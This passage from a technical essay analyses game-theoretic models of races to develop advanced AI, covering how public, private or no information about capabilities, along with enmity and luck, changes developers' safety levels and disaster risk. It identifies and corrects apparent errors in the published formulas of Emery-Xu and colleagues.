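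With public information, even two very strong racers take risks if their capabilities are close. The leader cuts safety whenever the gap is less than η, which happens with probability of about 2η/µ when µ is large. The average safety shortfall in these races is about a half, so the overall risk is roughly η/µ. Doubling µ therefore halves the risk under public information but divides it by four under private information. With η = 1, raising µ from 4 to 8 reduces the risk from 23 to 12 percent with public information and from 8 to 2 percent with private information.

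With n racers, the risk under private information falls in proportion to 1/µ^n, because the race is dangerous only if all of them are weak. Under public information, the risk still falls only in proportion to 1/µ, because one rival close to the leader is enough to make the race dangerous.

Some of the risk from close races remains even when µ is very large. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the public-information case to study a pledge by companies to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI, which would reduce enmity. They write that with two companies, µ = 10 and, in their example, η = 0.5, the winner has a more than 95 percent chance of being fully safe even without the pledge. But 95 percent is the winner's average safety level, and the gap between the companies is large enough for complete precautions in only 90 percent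 of races.

### When public information is safer

Public information is safer in the last row of the table, where enmity is 0.5. Lower enmity makes a laggard more willing to accept defeat, and a leader that can see its rival's capability can raise its own safety level as far as this allows. Halving the enmity η doubles the leader's safety level, up to the maximum of 1. With private information and two racers, the same change raises the safety level by at most a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

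The contrast is even greater at an enmity of 0.1, where the risk with µ = 1 is about 10 percent under public information but 39 percent under private information. As enmity approaches zero, the risk falls to zero under public information but only to 33 percent under private information. This remaining risk is strange, because racers with almost no enmity hardly care who wins.

This happens because a racer with almost no capability takes almost no precautions in this equilibrium, and its performance is close to zero. A stronger racer would be a safer winner, but it can't see its rival's capability, so it has to keep its own performance above zero in case its rival is weak. For example, a racer with a capability of 0.5 risks losing to a much more careless rival if it chooses a safety level above 0.5. If enmity is exactly zero, there is another equilibrium in which everybody takes complete precautions,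 because nobody gains by winning with fewer.

Armstrong and colleagues recognised that public information could be safer when both µ and enmity are low. Their formulas also imply that if µ is no greater than η, public information is safer at every enmity below 1, though the difference is small when enmity is high. With η = µ = 0.9, for example, the risk is 67 percent under public information and 68 percent under private information.

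### An error in the published condition

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a condition for public information to be the riskier of the two when there is no noise:

µ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η)

This doesn't match the 2013 formulas. If µ is at least η + 1, public information is riskier when

η/µ − η²/(3µ²) > (η + 1)²/(3µ²)

Multiplying both sides by 3µ² and rearranging gives

µ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η)

with a square where the article has a cube. The solutions that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive for races with noise turn into the 2013 formulas when m is infinite, so they lead to the square as well.

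The two conditions give different answers at η = 1 and µ = 2. The risk there is 4/12, or 33 percent, under private information and 1/2 − 1/12, or 42 percent, under public information. Under the condition with the square, public information is riskier when µ is above 5/3, which is correct here. The printed condition, with the cube, wrongly requires µ to be above 3. At η = 0.5, the correct boundary is µ = 1.67, but the printed condition puts it at 2.42. For values of µ between the correct and printed boundaries, the article therefore makes public information look safer than private information when it is actually riskier.

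The cube already appears in Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 working paper, so the journal's typesetters didn't introduce the error. The cube also conflicts with the article's main numerical example, in which η is 0.9 and µ is 1.44. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that public information is riskier in that example when decisiveness is high, but their printed condition would require µ to be above 2.84. Without noise, the 2013 formulas give almost exactly the same risk for both conditions, 49.5 percent.

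### More than two racers

With more racers, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. In the no-information case, this is the only effect of adding racers. A small safety cut of ε still has a chance of ε/µ of changing who wins, but the expected loss from it falls from ε/2 with two racers to ε/5 with five. Five racers therefore take complete precautions only if µ is at least 5η, compared with 2η for two.

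Under public information, extra racers make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. Bova and colleagues give this as the reason that safety falls as more companies compete. The average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of µ with two racers to a sixth with five. If µ is at least η, the disaster risk is

1 − µ/(η(n + 1)) + (µ − η)^(n+1)/(η(n + 1)µ^n)

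and if µ is smaller, the last term drops out.

Under private information, more racers can make the race either more or less dangerous. A racer takes complete precautions once its capability reaches T = ηn − η + 1. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)T) if µ is below T, and T^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise. The next table compares races with two and five racers at an enmity of 0.5.

| Capability spread (µ) | No information: 2 racers | 5 racers | Private information: 2 racers | 5 racers | Public information: 2 racers | 5 racers |
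|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 19% | 44% | 23% | 45% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 8% | 19% |

With private information and µ = 6, five racers are safer than two, even though each of them is less careful. A racer needs a capability of 3 to take complete precautions when there are five racers, compared with 1.5 when there are two. But all five are below 3 in only one race in 32, while two racers are both below 1.5 in one race in 16. When every racer falls short, the best of five is also usually closer to the level it needs. More racers reduce the risk once µ is above about 3.8.

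Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Splitting teams could help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. According to Gan, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also supports having fewer developers, because dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

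The formulas don't cover every merger, because they treat a merged team's capability as another random draw from 0 to µ, whereas in practice the team would combine its members' resources. Suppose all capabilities are public, enmity is 0.8, and a leader with a capability of 1.5 faces two laggards with 0.9 and 0.8. The leader's safety level is 0.75. If the laggards merge and reach a capability of 1.2, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the leader's safety level falls to 0.375. A merger between the leader and its closest rival would instead widen the gap and raise the safety level.

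### Is information hazardous?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Armstrong and colleagues present their race as an example. In their summary, danger increases the more teams know about their own capabilities and each other's. They recommend that teams share more when µ and enmity are low, and keep their knowledge private when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

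The claim combines two comparisons. The first is between racers that know nothing and racers that know at least their own capabilities. The formulas support this part at every positive enmity, every µ and every number of racers, but it has little practical use because a government or company can hardly make itself forget what it can do. The second comparison, between private and public information, matters more for policy because governments can decide whether to reveal their capabilities or allow inspections. Whether the claim holds for this comparison depends on enmity and µ, so it is too general.

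Racers that hadn't yet learned their capabilities would want whichever condition was safest, because Bova and colleagues' payoff formula implies that each racer's expected payoff at that stage is a fixed multiple of the winner's expected safety level. With two racers and an enmity of 0.5, the multiple is 0.75. If µ is 1, each racer expects 0.44 under public information and 0.33 under private information, so both would agree in advance to reveal their capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and µ = 4, both would agree to keep them secret.

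The result concerns only information about capabilities. All the racers know exactly how dangerous each safety level is, so the model doesn't cover a lab that slows down after learning that its technology is more dangerous than it thought. It also doesn't cover racers using information to enforce restraint. When Fudenberg and Koh let two firms observe and respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities made it harder to sustain a slower pace, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival noticed.

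In the 2016 journal version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues said their advice depends on the results holding in more realistic models. The most questionable assumption is that the better performer always wins, because the danger of public information comes from races where the two sides are nearly level. With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.01 between the sides, the leader's safety level is 0.0125, so disaster is almost certain. The leader accepts this because even a slightly higher safety level would let the laggard win. If luck also affected the result, a small increase in safety would only slightly reduce the leader's chance of winning.

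## Adding luck: how often laggards win and how much safety they give up

With an enmity of 0.8 and a capability gap of 0.01, disaster is almost certain without luck. Adding luck with a decisiveness of 5 leads both racers to choose a safety level of about 0.5, which cuts the risk to 50 percent.

Adding luck doesn't make every race safer. For A and B, who are 0.6 apart, the same change raises the risk from 25 to 27 percent, even though A's safety level rises from 0.75 to 0.84 and B's from 0.15 to 0.44. The risk rises because B, which is still less careful than A, now wins 27 percent of the time, whereas before it never won.

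### Solving the race

As before, a small cut in safety, ε, costs a racer ε times its chance of winning. If p is the leader's chance of winning, the logistic function makes the cut raise either racer's chance by m × p × (1 − p) × ε. Winning instead of losing is worth the racer's own safety level minus 1 − η times its rival's. In equilibrium the cost and the gain are equal for both racers, which gives two conditions:

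s(leader) − (1 − η) × s(laggard) = 1/(m(1 − p)) = (1 + e^(m·d))/m

s(laggard) − (1 − η) × s(leader) = 1/(m·p) = (1 + e^(−m·d))/m

The appendix to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the 2023 article, gives the same conditions in a different form. It uses the Lambert W function (the inverse of w × e^w) to turn each condition into an expression for one racer's safety level in terms of the other's. The two resulting equations have to be solved together on a computer.

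It is easier to work with the performance gap, d. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives the difference between the two safety levels. The capability gap, Δ, is that difference plus d, so

Δ = d + 2·sinh(m·d)/(m(2 − η))

where sinh(z) is half of e^z − e^(−z). Emery-Xu and colleagues don't give this equation, but it follows from their model whenever both safety levels are below 1. The right-hand side rises steadily with d, so each capability gap leads to exactly one performance gap. There is still no simple formula for d, but a calculator can find it by trial and error.

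The safety levels are simplest when enmity is 1, because a racer then gets nothing from its rival's safe win:

- The leader's safety level is (1 + e^(m·d))/m.
- The laggard's safety level is (1 + e^(−m·d))/m.
- The winner's expected safety level is 2·cosh(m·d)/m, where cosh(z) is half of e^z + e^(−z).

Two equally capable racers have a performance gap of zero, so each chooses a safety level of 2/m. The risk is then 1 − 2/m, which is 60 percent when m = 5 and 90 percent when m = 20, compared with 100 percent without luck. If m is 2 or less, they take complete precautions. For other levels of enmity, equal racers choose 2/(ηm), which equals the 0.5 found earlier when enmity is 0.8 and m = 5.

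### A laggard 0.67 behind

Suppose enmity is 1 and the capability gap is 0.67, which is the average gap when µ = 2. With m = 5, the equation gives a performance gap of 0.2, so m·d is 1. The leader's safety level is (1 + 2.72)/5 = 0.74 and the laggard's is (1 + 0.37)/5 = 0.27. The difference of 0.47 and the performance gap of 0.2 add up to the capability gap of 0.67.

The leader wins 73 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.73 × 0.74 = 0.54. That payoff would fall to 0.52 if the leader raised its safety level to 0.85, and to 0.53 if it cut its safety level to 0.65.

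The next table shows the same race at other levels of decisiveness.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 31% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 35% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 27% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 16% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 8% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 37% |
| No luck | 0.67 | 0 | 0% | 33% |

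The laggard wins far more often than its capability suggests because it takes fewer precautions than the leader. With m = 5, a racer 0.67 behind in performance would win only 3 percent of the time, but taking fewer precautions closes 70 percent of that gap and raises the laggard's chance to 27 percent. With m = 100, the laggard closes 94 percent of the gap, but a lead of a given size then has a much larger effect on who wins.

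More luck usually helps the laggard, but not always. When m is below about 1.4, both racers take complete precautions, so the laggard has only luck to rely on. Its chance of winning falls from 50 percent at m = 0 to 28 percent at m = 1.4. Above that level, cutting safety becomes worthwhile for the laggard but not for the leader, and the laggard's chance rises to 35 percent. Once m passes about 2.8, the leader starts cutting safety too, and the laggard's chance falls again.

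The risk rises from zero to a peak of 46 percent at m = 11 and then falls to 33 percent. A race with moderate luck is therefore more dangerous here than either a lottery or a race that the better performer always wins.

### Why luck can both raise and lower the risk

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck raises the risk by letting careless laggards win more often, but lowers it by reducing what racers gain from cutting safety. One way to compare these effects is to change m while holding the safety levels fixed, and then let the racers adjust. In the race above, the risk is 46 percent at m = 10. If m fell to 5 and nobody adjusted, the laggard would win 30 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and the risk would rise to 53 percent. But both racers then become more careful, which outweighs the laggard's extra wins and brings the risk down to 38 percent.

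When there is little luck to begin with, however, adding more increases the risk. If m fell from 100 to 20 and nobody adjusted, the laggard's chance of winning would jump from 1.6 to 30 percent, and the risk would rise from 37 to 55 percent. When the racers adjust, the risk is 44 percent, which is still above the original 37.

In this second case, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.64 to 0.60, again contrary to what the usual explanation suggests. Without luck, even the smallest lead in performance guarantees a win, so the leader can use almost all of its advantage for safety. When luck plays a small part, such a small lead is no longer enough, so the leader gives up some safety to widen it. The lead grows from 0.04 to 0.12, which is why the laggard wins only 8 percent of the time rather than 30. The leader starts raising its safety level again only when m falls below about 18, because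 a larger lead then gives less and less protection against bad luck.

The laggard's safety level rises steadily as luck increases. Without luck and with an enmity of 1, the laggard has nothing to lose by giving up all its precautions, because it never wins. Once it has some chance of winning, a disaster could deprive it of the prize.

### Which races luck makes safer

The table below gives the disaster risk for racers with an enmity of 1 and different capability gaps.

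| Capability gap (Δ) | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 55% | 71% | 76% | 70% |
| 0.67 | 19% | 38% | 46% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 24% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 9% | 8% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Luck always makes a race between equals safer. Without it, neither takes any precautions, so there is no careful leader for a careless laggard to beat by luck. At the other extreme, a leader that is more than 1 ahead takes complete precautions and is sure to win without luck. Luck can't make that race any safer, but it can let the laggard win.

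Between these extremes, the outcome depends on m multiplied by the capability gap. When enmity is 1, multiplying the equation for Δ by m gives

m·Δ = m·d + 2·sinh(m·d)

so m·Δ determines m·d, and with it each racer's chance of winning. For gaps of up to about 0.8, luck makes the race safer than it would be without luck if m·Δ is below 2.8, and more dangerous if it is above. At the boundary, the laggard wins 30 percent of the time. With m = 5, luck therefore reduces the risk for gaps of less than 0.55, but with m = 20 it does so only for gaps of less than 0.14.

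For every gap Δ between 0 and 1, the risk is highest when m·Δ is about 7.4. The laggard then wins about 15 percent of the time, and the winner's expected safety level is 19 percent lower than it would be without luck. The most dangerous level of decisiveness, m, falls as the gap grows, from about 25 at a gap of 0.3 to about 8 at a gap of 0.9.

The first row of the table shows that the closest racers respond most to falling decisiveness. If m falls from infinity to 5, the safety level of equal racers rises from 0 to 0.4, while the winner's expected safety level falls for racers who are 0.67 apart. These results contradict part of the 2022 draft, which reported that falling decisiveness makes racers much more careful unless they are close in capability. The published article corrects this and describes a rapid increase in safety even between equals.

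The draft also suggested that unpredictable progress in AI, which some writers had feared, might be safer than steady, predictable progress because developers would take fewer risks. The table supports this when developers are nearly level. But when one is well ahead and would otherwise have been careful, moderate unpredictability makes a disaster more likely.

### A similar peak in ordinary contests

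Economists have found a similar pattern in contests unrelated to safety. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) studies two players competing for a prize that one values more than the other. Their chances of winning follow the ratio function, whose exponent measures how accurately the contest rewards effort. As accuracy rises, the players' total effort and the winner's expected effort both rise at first and then fall.

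Much as in the race, competition is fiercest when both luck and effort matter, because the weaker player has a reasonable chance but has to work for it. Effort is wasted if luck decides everything. When only effort counts, the weaker player has little hope and the stronger one doesn't need to try very hard.

As players become more unequal, total effort peaks at a lower accuracy. According to Sahm's equations, it peaks at an exponent of 0.96 if the weaker player values the prize a fifth as much as the stronger one, and at 0.67 if the weaker player values it a tenth as much. At both peaks, the weaker player wins about 18 percent of the time. *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang, 2010) had already found that the accuracy that is best for a contest's organiser falls as the contestants' abilities move further apart.

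Cutting safety plays much the same part in a race as effort does in a contest, except that a losing contestant in these models is worse off for having made the effort, while a losing racer is no worse off for having been careless. An organiser who wants sales staff or athletes to try as hard as possible might choose a moderate amount of luck, but in a dangerous race that amount could be close to the worst for safety.

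### The average effect of decisiveness

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that more decisive races (those with higher m) are usually more dangerous. When information is public, they prove only that the average risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as m approaches zero. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply at first as m increases, then falls slightly once m is above 20.

The proof in the 2022 draft compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't rule out a peak in between. Its last line also reverses the inequality, which would make the race without luck the safer one. The result is still correct, and the risk reaches zero before m does. When both racers take complete precautions, the benefit to a racer of a small cut in safety equals the harm to that racer multiplied by mη and by its chance of losing. If m is at most 1/η, the benefit is smaller than the harm even for a racer that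 is almost certain to lose, so both racers keep complete precautions however large the gap between them. With an enmity of 0.9, this holds for every m below 1.1.

The equation for Δ also makes it possible to check the simulations. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main example, averaging over all the capability gaps gives these risks:

| Decisiveness (m) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | No luck |
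|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average disaster risk | 31% | 47% | 52% | 55% | 55% | 49% |

The draft gives average safety levels of 0.6885 for m = 4 and 0.5297 for m = 7, which match the first two figures. It lists enmity as 0.2 in this example, but that must be a misprint, because with that enmity and m = 4, everybody would take complete precautions and the average safety level would be 1.

The formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues print for the average risk under public information contains another error. It weights the leader's safety level by the leader's chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. Both racers know whom they are facing, so the weight should be the leader's chance of beating that particular rival. The simulated values agree with the correct weights, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula.

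As m rises from 20 towards infinity, races between near-equals keep getting more dangerous, but races with a clear leader get safer because the laggard wins less often. The second effect is slightly larger in this example, so the average risk falls by about five percentage points. Average risk would peak at a different level of decisiveness if the racers' capabilities were typically closer together or further apart.

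### A derivative with the wrong label

To explain why racers with public information respond so strongly to luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how a racer's chance of winning changes with m. Their expression (3), written in terms of the racer's lead in performance, d, is

m·e^(−m·d)/(1 + e^(−m·d))²

They present this as the derivative of the chance of winning with respect to m. It is actually the derivative with respect to performance, which shows how much a racer gains by giving up a little safety. With the safety levels held fixed, the derivative with respect to m is

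d·e^(−m·d)/(1 + e^(−m·d))²

The difference matters most when the racers perform equally well. Each then wins half the time whatever m is, so the correct derivative is zero. The printed expression instead equals m/4, and the article concludes that the leader's chance of winning changes rapidly with decisiveness.

The argument makes sense if we read m/4 as the reward for cutting safety. With m = 20, a racer level with its rival raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points when it cuts its safety level by 0.01. With m = 5, the same cut adds only 1.25 points. As decisiveness falls, level racers gain less from cutting safety, so they take more precautions.

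Even with this correction, the argument doesn't apply to every race with public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues set d to about zero because the leader barely outperforms the laggard when m is very large, but the chance of winning depends on m·d, which can still be large. In the race with a capability gap of 0.67 and m = 100, the performance gap is only 0.04, but m·d is 4.1 and the leader wins 98 percent of the time. The reward for an extra unit of performance is about 1.5, whereas m/4 would give 25. This is why luck makes equally capable racers much more careful but at first makes a clear leader less careful.

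Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same expression to compare public with private information, so that comparison also needs a different explanation.

### If the only choice is to pause or race

The leader's response to luck is also mixed when racers can't adjust their safety levels gradually. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that know the capability gap between them. Each decides whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant area. A state's safety level is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. The winner again depends on a logistic function, where σ = 1/m is the amount of luck.

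In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states may regard a disaster as worse than losing, and the model gives how much worse it must be for each state to pause. They conclude that more uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, and their formulas confirm this for the laggard. Suppose the gap is 0.3, a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. If the leader pauses and m is 10, the laggard will also pause only if a disaster is worse than losing by at least 3.9. If m is 5, which means more uncertainty, that threshold falls to 1.9.

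When a leader's rival keeps racing, more luck can instead make the leader less willing to pause. With the same gap and m = 10, the leader pauses even if a disaster is no worse than losing, because its lead is large enough to survive the pause. With m = 5, it pauses only if a disaster is at least 0.15 worse than losing, because its lead protects it less against bad luck and a pause is therefore riskier.

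### Decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to put safety first in the early stages of a project, when nobody knows how to succeed, and to take more risks as the path becomes clearer. Their main example is the atomic bomb. Early in the race, American, German and Soviet scientists published important results on nuclear fission in open journals. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as a bomb seemed more achievable. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and the first test went ahead despite Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

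The sequence fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. Publishing in open journals shows that scientists weren't keeping secrets, but it doesn't show that they were taking precautions. The war also raised the stakes during the same years, which would have encouraged risk-taking even if decisiveness had stayed the same. And American leaders didn't know how far Germany had got, so the race isn't a test of what happens when capabilities are public.

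## What racers know when luck also matters

When luck also affects who wins, a leader that can see a close rival behind it is under less pressure. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that luck can make openness safer instead of more dangerous. They find that, unless a race is highly decisive, it is safer for racers to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

Luck does make races between equals much safer, as the paper claims. But the paper's formula for private information contains an error that makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is. With the error corrected, secrecy is the safer condition in the paper's main example, even at the levels of decisiveness where the paper reports the opposite.

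### The case for openness

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare all three information conditions and report that having no information is never riskier than having private information, so racers would be better off not knowing even their own capabilities. A racer that knows nothing has an even chance of being the laggard and can't tell whether cutting safety will help or harm it.

Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, m. In the main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. At very low m, racers take complete precautions in both conditions.

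In their explanation, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Racers that discover they are far apart compete less, while racers that discover they are close cut safety sharply to win. Luck reduces the second effect because a small cut no longer decides the race. Under private information, racers never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to respond more slowly as luck increases.

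A 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, had already made part of this argument. In a race without luck, an infinitesimal cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so a racer's expected payoff jumps and somebody always has a reason to make the cut. When luck matters, the expected payoff has no such jump, and a racer has to compare the percentage fall in its safety with the percentage rise in its chance of winning.

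One reader of the post concluded that giving teams more information about each other probably isn't a problem, because nobody knows for certain who will win and a team that comes second may still capture much of the value. According to the post, uncertainty about a rival's capability also smooths the cliff, much as luck does. This seems to strengthen the case for openness, because if secrecy has already removed the cliff, luck should make more difference when capabilities are public.

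In an August 2022 summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading AI labs regularly published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which seemed to contradict the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. This is weak evidence against that model, because it also predicts that a leader with a large enough advantage takes complete precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively recommended openness in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

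### Racers with no information

With no information, both racers choose the same safety level, s, so the gap in performance equals the gap in capability, Δ. As before, the added risk from a small cut in safety, ε, lowers a racer's expected payoff by ε/2.

Against a particular rival, the cut raises the racer's chance of winning, p, by ε × m × p × (1 − p). The racer doesn't know its rival, so it has to average m × p × (1 − p) over every gap it might face. We call this average the reward for cutting safety.

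Two capabilities drawn at random from 0 to µ are more often close together than far apart. The density of a gap of size Δ is 2(µ − Δ)/µ². Multiplying this by m × p × (1 − p) and integrating by parts leaves the integral of tanh(m·Δ/2) from 0 to µ, divided by µ². The result is

reward = 2·ln cosh(m·µ/2)/(m·µ²)

Winning is worth ηs more than losing. In equilibrium, ηs times the reward equals 1/2, so

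s = m·µ²/(4η·ln cosh(m·µ/2))

with a maximum of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues write their solution in a different form, but it gives the same safety levels.

When µ and enmity are both 1, the disaster risk is 25 percent at m = 4, 42 percent at m = 10 and 50 percent without luck. Each increase in luck makes this race safer. Both racers always take the same precautions, so luck never helps a less careful racer who is behind.

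### Testing the formula for private information

For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues use a function F(c), which is the probability that a racer's capability plus the difference between the two racers' luck is below c. They give the safety level of a racer with capability x as

s(x) = (the integral of F(c)^η from −∞ to x) / F(x)^η

again with a maximum of 1.

The new calculations below solve the published model again. They do not appear in the article or in any reply to it, and no correction to the article seems to have been published.

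A simple way to check these results is to let µ shrink towards zero. Every racer then has practically the same capability, so learning each other's capability tells racers nothing new, and the three information conditions must give the same answer. When enmity is 1, both the no-information formula and the public-information solution give s = 2/m.

The private-information formula gives a different answer. When capabilities are all zero, F is the logistic function, so F(0) is 1/2 and the integral of F from −∞ to 0 is (ln 2)/m. Dividing the integral by F(0) gives 2(ln 2)/m, or about 1.39/m. With m = 5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.28 and a risk of 72 percent, instead of the correct 0.40 and 60 percent.

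We can also check directly that the formula's safety level of 0.28 isn't an equilibrium. If both racers choose it, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.139. If either racer alone raised its safety level to 0.34, it would still win 42 percent of the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.144.

The error comes from a step that is correct when there is no luck. Strong racers use part of their advantage to be safer, which makes the race closer and a cut in safety more valuable. The published solution applies this reasoning to capability and luck combined, as if a rival that is going to be lucky could use part of its luck to be safer.

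But racers choose their safety levels before they know who will be lucky, so they can't adjust to luck as they can to their own capability. Treating luck as known makes the race look closer than it is, and so exaggerates the reward for cutting safety. In the example with equal capabilities, the formula makes differences in luck 31 percent too small and the reward 44 percent too large.

As m grows without limit, luck and the error both disappear, and the formula becomes x/(1 + η), as in the race without luck. In the cases solved below, the formula overstates the risk under private information at every finite m. The case for openness depends on a comparison that includes this risk.

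### A race with two kinds of racer

The correct private-information race has no simple solution with the range of capabilities used so far, but it is much easier to solve with only two possible capabilities. Suppose each racer is equally likely to be weak, with a capability of 0, or strong, with a capability of 0.509, and that enmity is 1 and m is 4.

When enmity is 1, a racer gets nothing if its rival wins. In equilibrium, its safety level is therefore its chance of winning divided by the reward for cutting safety.

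With no information, both racers choose the same safety level, so a strong racer leads a weak one by the full 0.509 in performance and wins 88 percent of the time. The racers are equally strong half the time, and p × (1 − p) is then 0.25. When they are unequal, it is 0.102. The reward is therefore 4 × (0.125 + 0.051) = 0.70, and each racer's safety level is 0.5/0.70 = 0.71.

**Private information.** Strong racers are now safer than weak ones, so the performance gap between them is only 0.25. A strong racer beats a weak one 73 percent of the time. Half of its races are against another strong racer, so it wins about 62 percent overall, while a weak racer wins 38 percent. The reward is 4 × (0.125 + 0.098) = 0.89 for both. Strong racers therefore choose a safety level of 0.62/0.89 = 0.69, and weak ones choose 0.38/0.89 = 0.43. The safety gap of 0.26 plus the performance gap of 0.25 equals the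 capability gap, as it should.

**Public information.** Two equal racers, whether both strong or both weak, know that the race is as close as it can be. The reward is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and each chooses a safety level of 0.5. When one racer is strong and the other is weak, the performance gap is 0.16 and the strong racer wins 66 percent of the time. The reward is then 0.90, and the strong racer chooses a safety level of 0.73 while the weak one chooses 0.38.

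The table gives the resulting disaster risks.

| Racers | How often they meet | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 25% | 29% | 31% | 50% |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 29% | 38% | 39% |
| Both weak | 25% | 29% | 57% | 50% |
| Average | | 29% | 41% | 45% |

Each increase in what racers know makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues also found for races without luck. The published formula would have put the average risk under private information at 54 percent, making private information the most dangerous condition instead of the middle one.

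Openness helps when both racers are weak. With private information, a weak racer has to allow for the chance that its rival is strong, so it takes more risks than it would if it could see that its rival was weak too. This is the harm that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect openness to prevent. But openness does more harm when both racers are strong. A strong racer that can't see its rival has good reason to expect an advantage, so it can be careful. If it learns that its rival is just as strong, it lowers its safety level from 0.69 to 0.5.

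In the unequal race, learning who is ahead makes the strong racer a little more careful but the weak one less careful, and the two changes almost cancel out. This result is more surprising, because openness is supposed to reduce competition in unequal races.

A racer that loses suffers nothing from its own carelessness, so a weak racer that learns its rival is strong has even less reason to take precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that public knowledge prevents weak laggards from cutting corners. That might be true if racers had to spend resources to take part, or if a losing project could cause a disaster, but neither is the case in their basic model.

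### The published example, solved again

In the two-type race, secrecy can be safer at m = 4, but the racers' capabilities differ from those in the article. Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, needs a numerical solution. One way to find it is to approximate the range of capabilities with five weighted values and adjust the safety level at each one until no racer gains by changing its own.

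The table compares the disaster risks from this method with those from the published formula. The figures for public information come from the solution in the previous section.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved again | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 43% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

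Under the published formula, private information is riskier than public information at m = 4 but safer at m = 7. Emery-Xu and colleagues report this crossing at m = 6. The corrected results have no crossing. Private information is safer by eight or nine percentage points at all three levels of decisiveness, and the difference disappears only when there is no luck.

The risk is still greater under public information when luck matters even more. At m = 2, it is about 3 percent under public information and 1 percent under private information.

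The table supports some of the article's other conclusions. The risk under private information rises with decisiveness, and having no information is safest in every row with luck and in the two-type race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues' general result that private information is never safer than no information would need a new proof, because it relies on comparing the no-information level with the faulty formula.

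Such a proof couldn't just show that racers with no information are more careful than every racer with private information, because that isn't always true. With m = 7, racers with no information all choose a safety level of about 0.93, but the strongest racers with private information choose slightly higher levels. The no-information race is still safer on average because weaker racers with private information take much more risk.

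### Why luck helps secret races too

Even after the correction, the argument from the cliff leaves it unclear why adding luck makes secret races so much safer, since secrecy has already smoothed the cliff.

Luck also reduces the reward for cutting safety under private information. In the main example, a racer in the middle of the range has a capability of 0.72. Without luck, its chance of winning would rise at a rate of 1.47 per unit of safety given up. As luck increases, the rate falls to 1.34 at m = 10 and 0.84 at m = 4. The racer's safety level rises from 0.38 to 0.44 and then to 0.68.

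Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a much weaker response. They estimated how the winner's chances depend on decisiveness from a race with a typical gap between the winner and the loser, which they put at a sixth of µ, or 0.24. That is close to the average performance gap without luck. But the expression they then use contains a gap of about 6.4 instead, which is impossible in the example because performance always lies between −1 and 1.44. With a gap that large, almost nothing would change the result of the race, so the expression makes racers with private information look indifferent to luck.

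Even the correct average gap would be misleading, because a racer with private information might face a near-equal, against which a small cut in safety is very valuable, or a rival far ahead or behind, against which the cut hardly matters. The reward for the cut is the average over all these possibilities, so it doesn't fall to zero as luck disappears, even though the chance of changing the result against any particular distant rival does.

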